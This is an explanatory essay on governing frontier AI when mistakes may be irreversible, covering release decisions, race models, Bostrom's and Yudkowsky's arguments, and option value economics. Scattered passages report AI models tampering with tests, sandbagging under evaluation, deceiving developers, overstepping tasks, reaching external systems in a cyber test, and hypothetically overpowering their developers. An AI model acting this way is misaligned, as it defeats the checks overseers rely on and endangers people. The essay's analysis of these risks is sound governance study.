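# Governing advanced AI when some mistakes cannot be undone: the case for acting early and the international institutions proposed

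## What is being governed, and what counts as an irreversible mistake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or operating a computer for a user. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to govern frontier AI, largely because some failures could be permanent and proof that one is coming may arrive late.

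Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. The word has become harder to interpret since September 2026, because the US government now also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that President Trump coined that usage after complaining about the word "AI".

### Who builds it

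Developers train a frontier model rather than writing out the rules it follows. They feed text, images and other data through a large network of simple computing units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Further rounds of training shape particular skills and behaviour. The resulting connection strengths, called the model weights, are a long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also says that even developers often cannot predict which capabilities a model will acquire, so a regulator cannot assess a model just by inspecting its design, as one might with a bridge.

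Few organisations can pay for this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US non-profit, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. A handful of companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

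### What governing it covers

AI governance is the set of laws, norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In *AI Governance*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, Dafoe stresses that it consists of much more than acts of governments. A company's internal rule about when to stop a training run and a professional norm among engineers are both governance. Dafoe also uses the term in a normative sense, to mean the aspiration that these arrangements should produce good decisions.

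Rules can apply at several stages of a model's life. A rule on training acts before the system exists, for instance by limiting the compute (computing power, measured in operations or chips) that a developer may use. The next stage is testing, where outsiders depend heavily on the companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Testing also achieves little if failing has no consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed US framework for mandatory government evaluation before release on these grounds, because the evaluator could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

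Internal use is easier to overlook. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research before any customer sees it, and a law that applies only to products on sale does not cover this use. The gap matters more as companies start using their models to build the next ones.

A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which helps researchers and poorer countries but gives up nearly all of that control.

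Governance can also address pace, meaning how quickly one generation of models follows another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators have time to confirm it, not that training halts.

Some of the harm that such rules aim to prevent would come from people misusing a system that works as designed, and some from misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. This gap can arise without malice because training rewards what the developer can measure, which is often an imperfect stand-in for the goal. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. A capable enough misaligned system could lead to loss of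 control, where people can no longer correct or stop it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that, though they were improving in relevant areas. By September Amodei was more worried, after an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Three tests for an irreversible mistake

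An irreversible mistake is one whose effects are impossible to undo, or cost far more to undo than the mistake would have cost to avoid. The definition includes cost because much damage is repairable in principle. Engineers can pump spilled solvent out of groundwater, for example, but a sound storage tank would have been far cheaper.

Whether a mistake can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. A badly broken leg causes months of pain and lost wages, but the bone usually heals. If someone deletes the only copy of an unimportant photograph, the loss is irreversible, though the owner may never notice it.

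Three tests help to sort the cases that matter for AI: whether anyone can stop the cause, whether anyone can repair the damage, and whether anyone remains able to do either.

Suppose a company discovers that a chatbot on its own servers has been giving dangerous medical advice. It can stop the advice that afternoon by withdrawing the model. If a patient has died after following the advice, no one can undo the death. But the company, the regulator and the courts still function, and they can make a repeat less likely.

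Now suppose the company had published the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. No one can then stop the cause. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Publishing the weights of a weak model is like deleting the photograph, which is permanent but harmless. Publishing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would create a lasting danger, which better vaccines or tighter controls on laboratory supplies might reduce but would not remove. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that kind of help.

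Loss of control fails the last test because, by definition, the people who would have to correct the mistake no longer can. Misaligned AI could lead to it, but so could perfectly obedient AI. Dafoe warns that ubiquitous surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule more robust. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard for later people to change.

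This last test deserves the most weight. Every fatal air crash causes irreparable damage, but societies still allow flying, in large part because investigators can find the fault and airlines can fix the fleet. Ordinary safety regulation relies on people learning from accidents in this way, and it can tolerate even terrible, irreparable losses as long as people can still act on what they have learned. Real cases will be less clear than these examples. An operator might regain control of a system only after months, or only by shutting down services that hospitals depend on, and the question then is how much harm the delay or shutdown would cause.

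### The evidence dilemma

Some AI mistakes may be irreversible, which makes it harder to justify waiting for proof of harm. Researchers call this problem the evidence dilemma. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" for those decisions, because research on the effects of AI moves more slowly than AI itself.

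The panel gave several reasons for the lag. Companies hold information about their systems that outsiders lack. Models reach near-perfect scores on more and more of the standard tests, so those tests can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models were trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores. Others can recognise when they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability. Methods for assessing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are immature.

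Acting early has its own dangers. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who move too soon may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules. A legislature can in principle repeal a bad law, but it cannot recover the lost time. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, also describes losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers hope, people will die during any delay who would otherwise have lived, and that loss fails the repair test as surely as an accident does. Moving too slowly and moving too fast can therefore both cause irreparable losses. The last test may distinguish them, because a society that has moved too slowly can usually still change course.

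The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and pointed to tests that are harder to game, methods for examining the inside of a model, monitoring after release, and databases of incidents. These could each shorten the lag but would not eliminate it, and monitoring after release detects a problem only once the system is in use.

### The position in December 2026

AI capabilities are rising fast. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. AI now does part of the work of building AI, which Amodei names as the main driver of a drastic acceleration that he dates to roughly the summer of 2026. On 30 November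 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, noted that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's limits are voluntary, and no binding international limit on the development of frontier AI is in force. China Daily (2026), in *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, reported an international agreement on AI in July. The European Union's AI Act binds its member states, but it attaches duties to models on the EU market and does not limit what anyone may train. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks and open a channel for AI incidents, which restricts neither side's development. Even on autonomous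 weapons, a much narrower subject, negotiators in Geneva agreed only to extend their talks for two more years, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

### When to act, and through which institution

People who accept most of this still disagree about timing. When the panel's findings came out, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Others would wait until specific harms show which rules work. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now. On that view, the right moment depends on whether anyone can use the extra time, as well as on how close the danger is.

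The other dispute is about who should act. In June Amodei proposed binding national tests for frontier models, along the lines of the US aviation regulator. The September plan went further, starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to the source of the plan. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify. The statement does not offer this as a substitute for government action, but it predicts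 that AI will advance faster than governments can respond.

Proposals for international action range from a shared scientific body to a treaty that halts development. Between these are common rules with inspectors and a joint project or leading coalition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first. The choice of institution also depends on how soon the danger is expected. Companies and national governments can act within months, while a new international body with inspection powers would probably take years to build, so anyone who thinks the danger is close has to rely, at least at first, on existing institutions.

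## Why one discipline or one country is not enough

The institutions that govern frontier AI will have to decide particular cases, such as whether a developer may release a model much stronger than its last one. These decisions require more than machine learning expertise, and a single government cannot fully enforce them.

### One release decision, field by field

Suppose a company has finished training an advanced AI model and wants to sell access in six weeks. Machine learning researchers go first, measuring what the model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat, because everyone else depends on those measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and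 more inclined to overstep its task. Without those tests, the company would have seen only that the model was more capable.

Security specialists then work out what an attacker could do with it. Four weeks before that decision, OpenAI had judged in *Path to Astra* that the preceding model, Astra, met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Security specialists must also contain the model during testing. In August an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cyber test, and the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).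 A company that leaves security until the end can therefore cause harm before it decides whether to release a model.

Someone who has worked in a biology laboratory is more likely to notice which of a model's answers are dangerous. Much of what sounds alarming is in any textbook, while a dull tip about why a cell culture keeps dying may be exactly what a novice lacks. Without biologists, a company may block harmless coursework and allow the dangerous tip. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities separately. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

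Safety engineers assume that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so they want several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such layers: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use and protections against misuse after release. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, a monitor built from the same model it watches may miss the same problems that the model misses.

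Engineers would also ask whether release has to be all or nothing. In September Google gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon instead of releasing it to the general public, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, keeping a model from customers does not end the risk. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), described an unreleased model that Anthropic staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation.

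Economists examine who loses and who benefits from a delay. The developer loses sales, while most of the people the delay protects are not its customers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), titled after a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, notes that several heads of AI companies had put that probability at about 10–25% and continued development without slowing down. A rule that doesn't account for the incentive to avoid delay relies on companies to report bad results even when doing so loses them money.

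Lawyers turn intentions into legal duties and establish who is responsible for a breach, but their definitions may not match the engineers'. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, and notes that the company's older internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model could therefore fall outside a statute and still be flagged under the internal framework. Lawmakers who work without machine learning researchers also write rules that depend on tools that do not yet exist. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical expertise that governance needs, gives examples of such rules from EU, US and Chinese texts.

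Political scientists study who can make others comply with a decision. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. An informal request is quick, but it sets no standard for the next company. A rule designed without attention to politics may be well drafted but have no one in power willing to enforce it.

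Ethicists then have to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to whom. No measurement can settle how to weigh a patient who would gain from faster research against a stranger exposed to a cyberattack. If nobody raises the question, the engineer who picks the pass mark usually ends up answering it.

The outcome is often a partial release or a delay. In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Such decisions may be sound and still leave outsiders without a say. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not make that decision.

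### Technical landscape, politics and ideal governance

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divides AI governance into three clusters and compares them to building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI could do, when, and how safely, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. Politics covers competing motives, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses, and how these groups might harm one another. Ideal governance is like the city's master plan, and covers the laws, norms and infrastructure that people would choose if they could cooperate.

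In the release case, the strength of the safeguards falls under the technical landscape, the chance that a rival will exploit a delay under politics, and the requirements of a good release rule under ideal governance. These clusters depend on one another. For example, Dafoe asks how far outsiders could observe that a system is safe. This is a technical question, but the answer limits the agreements that states can make. Even the technical cluster draws on economic modelling, the history of technology and neuroscience as well as AI.

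The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, as Dafoe acknowledges, so it gives less attention to harms people already suffer, such as discrimination. In the later handbook chapter, Dafoe argued that work on different kinds of risk often overlaps, and that the knowledge needed to solve any one problem may be spread across many disciplines.

### How far the fields work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one such divide, between AI safety researchers, who have concentrated on robustness, control and long-term catastrophe, and AI ethics researchers, who have concentrated on fairness, accountability and present harm. They used a keyword list for each field, and then a language model, to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected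 papers matched keywords from both lists.

They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one camp, a higher share than chance would explain when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, against an expected 21.5%.

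The gap is probably real, but the headline figure may exaggerate it. The study labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to get the same label whatever their background. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. The study also classed 51% of the repeat authors as mixed. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Much of that dependence on a few people therefore reflects how co-authorship works in general. Most of the conferences are in computer science, so the results are little guide to cooperation with biologists or lawyers.

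Views of AI risk also vary with expertise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew least about such concepts, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less than others about standard machine learning.

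Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. Causation could also run in either direction, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces about 40% of root disagreements over existential risk to differing causal models and 26% to forecasts, but only 11% to values. If that is right, evidence from other fields could narrow many of these disputes. For example, a security specialist can test a claim about how an attack would unfold.

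### Why caution at home is not enough

Even a country with all this expertise would still be exposed to decisions made elsewhere. An engineered pathogen, a stolen set of model weights or an AI agent loose on the internet can cross a border before a government responds. Dafoe describes the main AI risks as what economists call negative externalities, harms to people who had no part in the decision, and adds that these harms extend across generations as well as borders.

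Protection from irreversible harm from AI is largely a public good. When someone prevents a pandemic, nobody can exclude any country from the benefit, and one country's protection does not reduce another's. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. This problem arises when one careless developer could endanger everyone. Some precautions avoid it. For example, a hospital that checks its own diagnostic software protects its own patients, and a country can require such checks without the cooperation of others.

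A cautious country may also fall behind others. If one government holds its developers back for a year and another does not, the first country loses revenue and perhaps military standing, but its citizens still face the risk from the other country's models. That risk may even increase if the less careful developer takes the lead.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over three rounds, with participants seeing one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel gave this risk a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different events, and the severity score and probability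 are averages of opinion rather than tested forecasts. The panel judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks overall, but developers and governance bodies most responsible for reducing them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

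Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, each expects to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay fully safe.

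With a third team, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.005, but each team expects to win only a third of the time, so the added risk cancels only about 0.0033 of that gain. Each team now benefits from cutting corners until safety has fallen to two-thirds, which means that adding one competitor has raised the probability of disaster from zero to one in three.

Information can make matters worse. If teams know their own capability, weak ones cut safety to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.3, because a more careful leader would give its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

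| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

The pattern has exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 4, the probability of disaster is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

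The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose once, only one team wins the prize, and safety never makes a product more useful or easier to sell. It also leaves out regulators, although verifiable agreements might let rivals leave the equilibrium together. Its result about information concerns capabilities, so it does not justify keeping safety methods or accident reports secret. It does suggest that publishing detailed capability results has a drawback, which governments should weigh against the benefit of warning everyone else.

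Companies have recently accepted expensive delays, so the real race is less extreme than the version of the model with e = 1. A large lead may partly explain why they accepted them. In the full-information case, a leader has more room for caution when its lead is larger, which fits Karpf's observation that Anthropic proposed to slow a race it was winning. A company whose lead is shrinking may be less willing to delay.

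### Does wider participation slow decisions?

Involving eight fields and several governments slows decisions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. If a review takes a year and companies release new models every few months, its conclusions will describe systems that are already out of date. Involving more people can also make it unclear who is responsible. Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse. If everyone on a committee has approved a release, no particular member has a reason to stop it.

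The objection is strongest against giving every participant a vote. A biologist can report that a model helps novices with dangerous work without also deciding whether to release it. The UN's scientific panel, whose members come from many disciplines and regions, assesses evidence but doesn't make rulings. One named official or body can then decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons. Someone still has to choose what happens if that date passes without a decision. If the release goes ahead, the company gains by dragging out the review, and if it doesn't, any reviewer can block the model by stalling. When a model could do irreversible harm, wrongly blocking it is usually less harmful than wrongly releasing it, though blocking it may keep a useful medical tool from patients.

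The problem is harder between states because no authority can set a deadline for a sovereign government. An agreement could start with just a few governments, since most notable models come from the United States and China, and two governments could agree much faster than 190. But the other countries would still bear the risk, and some could host a developer that wanted to escape the agreed limits.

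## The case for acting before the harm is proved

Governments will have to decide how much evidence of danger they need before they restrict a developer. Anticipatory governance means preparing rules, research and institutions before anyone has proved that a technology is harmful. Its supporters argue that some mistakes would leave nobody able to learn from them. They also draw on a result from environmental economics that when a step is hard to reverse, waiting for more information before taking it has a value of its own.

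### Bostrom on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war does not count, because humanity could eventually recover. People learned to manage ordinary dangers, such as epidemics and industrial accidents like Bhopal and Chernobyl, by living through many of them. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention in advance.

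The argument has five premises:

1. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can put the error right. (True by definition.)
2. Trial and error works only if someone survives the error and can correct it. (Conceptual.)
3. Some technologies that people are likely to develop carry a real risk of existential catastrophe. (Empirical.)
4. People can foresee enough of the danger to reduce it in advance. (Empirical.)
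5. The reduction in risk is worth the cost of the precautions. (Partly empirical, partly a matter of values.)

The risk in premise 3 need not be large. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but added that even 1% would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. These estimates are subjective, and Bostrom defends using them. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew then.

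Premise 4 is harder to defend, because acting early on foresight alone can mean preparing for the wrong danger. Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, over a horizon of a century or more, so events have not refuted it. But a government that had followed it in 2002 would have directed its early effort at self-replicating nanorobots, which nobody has built.

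No one can learn from an existential catastrophe, but people might learn enough from smaller accidents to avoid one. Supporters of early action therefore need a reason to think that people will not learn enough this way.

### Yudkowsky on the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives such a reason in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and alignment is the work of preventing misalignment. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. The main steps are:

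1. Someone will build such a system, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. (Empirical.)
2. If the system is misaligned it will kill everyone, so there will be no second try. (Empirical.)
3. Developers must therefore do their trial and error on weaker systems. (Follows from premise 2.)
4. Some of the problems that matter will appear only in the dangerous systems. (Empirical.)
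5. Developers are not on course to find methods that work on weak systems and continue to work on dangerous ones. (Empirical.)

Yudkowsky concludes that the first dangerous system will almost certainly kill everyone. He expects that researchers would learn to make such a system safe, as they solve other hard problems, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped function that worked poorly when a network had many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works better. They had decades to find it because the shortcomings of the earlier networks did not cause any deaths.

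Yudkowsky also thinks AI developers will be short of time. He expects that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A careful leader therefore cannot solve the problem by stopping at a weak, safe system.

Premise 4 separates this case from ordinary engineering, where engineers can learn much about a bridge from a small model. A weak AI system that tries to deceive its developers will probably fail, and they can correct it. A stronger one might behave well until it could win a conflict with them. The developers cannot safely test what it would do with a real chance to overpower them, because the test would mean giving it that chance. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they foresee all the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on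 the real system.

Some of the evidence since then favours those who hope to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky expected deliberate deception of programmers to appear at the superintelligent level, but OpenAI found enough deception in GPT-6.1 Astra to cancel its release. Researchers can therefore study at least one of these problems before it is lethal. But Yudkowsky also guessed, while admitting his ignorance, that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after deception does.

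Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later made the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called the central thesis unproven because its empirical premises depend on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

A reader can doubt every one of these premises and still find the risk serious. If each of the four empirical premises has a 60% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four are true is about 13%. That is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty but well above the 1% that Bostrom thought worth serious attention. This probability doesn't settle what to do, because delay also has downsides.

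### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how to weigh those costs while studying wild land. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or wait ten years. If it waits, it can still build the dam, but if it builds now and people come to value the valley more, it cannot get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn adds to the value of preserving the land, even for a decision-maker who does not dislike risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who considers only the average of the possible outcomes, and ignores what later information might reveal, will take irreversible steps too readily.

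Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. It is a form of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, quasi-option value matters when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

A small example shows how much can depend on reversibility. A new technology earns 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, in which case using it in the second period causes a loss of 150. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if no one has used it. The table compares three choices.

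| Choice | Result if harmless (0.9) | Result if harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use now, with no way to withdraw | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then use only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Use now, and withdraw for 5 if harmful | 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 18.5 |

Irreversible use is worth 20 − 15 = 5, which is better than never using the technology. A planner who only compares expected benefits with expected harms will therefore go ahead. But waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it avoids the loss while giving up only one period of earnings. If the planner learned nothing by waiting, that advantage would disappear.

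If the planner can withdraw the technology at a cost of 5 before the loss occurs, using it now is worth 10 + 9 − 0.5 = 18.5, about twice as much as waiting. The probability of harm and the size of the potential loss are the same as before, so the cost of withdrawal alone determines whether waiting is better than early use. In this example, early use remains the better choice until withdrawal costs more than 100.

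The probability of harm matters too. The expected benefits of irreversible use exceed its expected harms whenever that probability is below about 13%, but irreversible use is better than waiting only below about 7%. Between those figures, a planner who ignores the chance to learn will go ahead when it would be better to wait.

A planner often will not know whether withdrawing an AI system will work. With a loss of 150, waiting is better than early use only if the chance that withdrawal fails is above about 70%. With a loss of 1,500, waiting is better once that chance reaches about 6%. People who disagree about acting early may therefore agree on how likely an AI system is to be harmful but differ over how bad the harm would be or whether anyone could still stop it. No one has established whether AI failures are irreversible.

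Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like those of an investment, may be impossible to recover. A country that closes its chip factories and loses their engineers cannot quickly reopen them if the danger turns out to be small. A six-week delay to a training run is much easier to reverse. The irreversibility effect therefore favours precautions that a government can easily lift, and counts against permanent bans when the evidence is likely to improve.

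### When a technology spreads gradually

Governments usually have to decide how widely a technology should be used. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some conclusions about option value change when development is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. For example, hospitals might adopt an AI system years after advertisers do, and society can watch what happens in the meantime.

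In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of gradual adoption. Their economy has many sectors, all of which start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may be coming, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, but nobody knows when. If it comes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage proportional to how capable the technology has become. Some of these sectors then find that they cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

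A planner who wants the greatest total output, with future output discounted, should switch a sector when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − G)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which improve at yearly rates G and g respectively. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old output it gives up plus the damage in excess of its new output. Here d is the damage as a multiple of new output, and r is the discount rate.

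Adoption should be gradual because both sides of the condition change over time. As the new technology improves relative to the old one, the gain from switching grows. Each year without a disaster also makes it less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster will happen and, if it does, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Sectors with little potential for damage should switch first and the most dangerous ones last. In the model, adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

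Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. They assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors cannot return to the old technology after adopting the new one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

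This happens for two reasons. First, a technology that improves faster is more capable when a disaster arrives, so it does more damage. Second, when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of the discounted total comes from the distant future. A disaster that spoils all the later years therefore reduces that total far more than missing a few early years would.

The result depends on the stage of adoption as well as the size of the damage. With these numbers, optimal adoption after 20 years is about 3% of sectors for the slower technology and 5% for the faster one, because the faster one offers larger gains early on. By year 40, it is about 78% for the slower technology and 30% for the faster one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal throughout. If the size of the damage is unknown,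 any chance that it is large lengthens the optimal delay.

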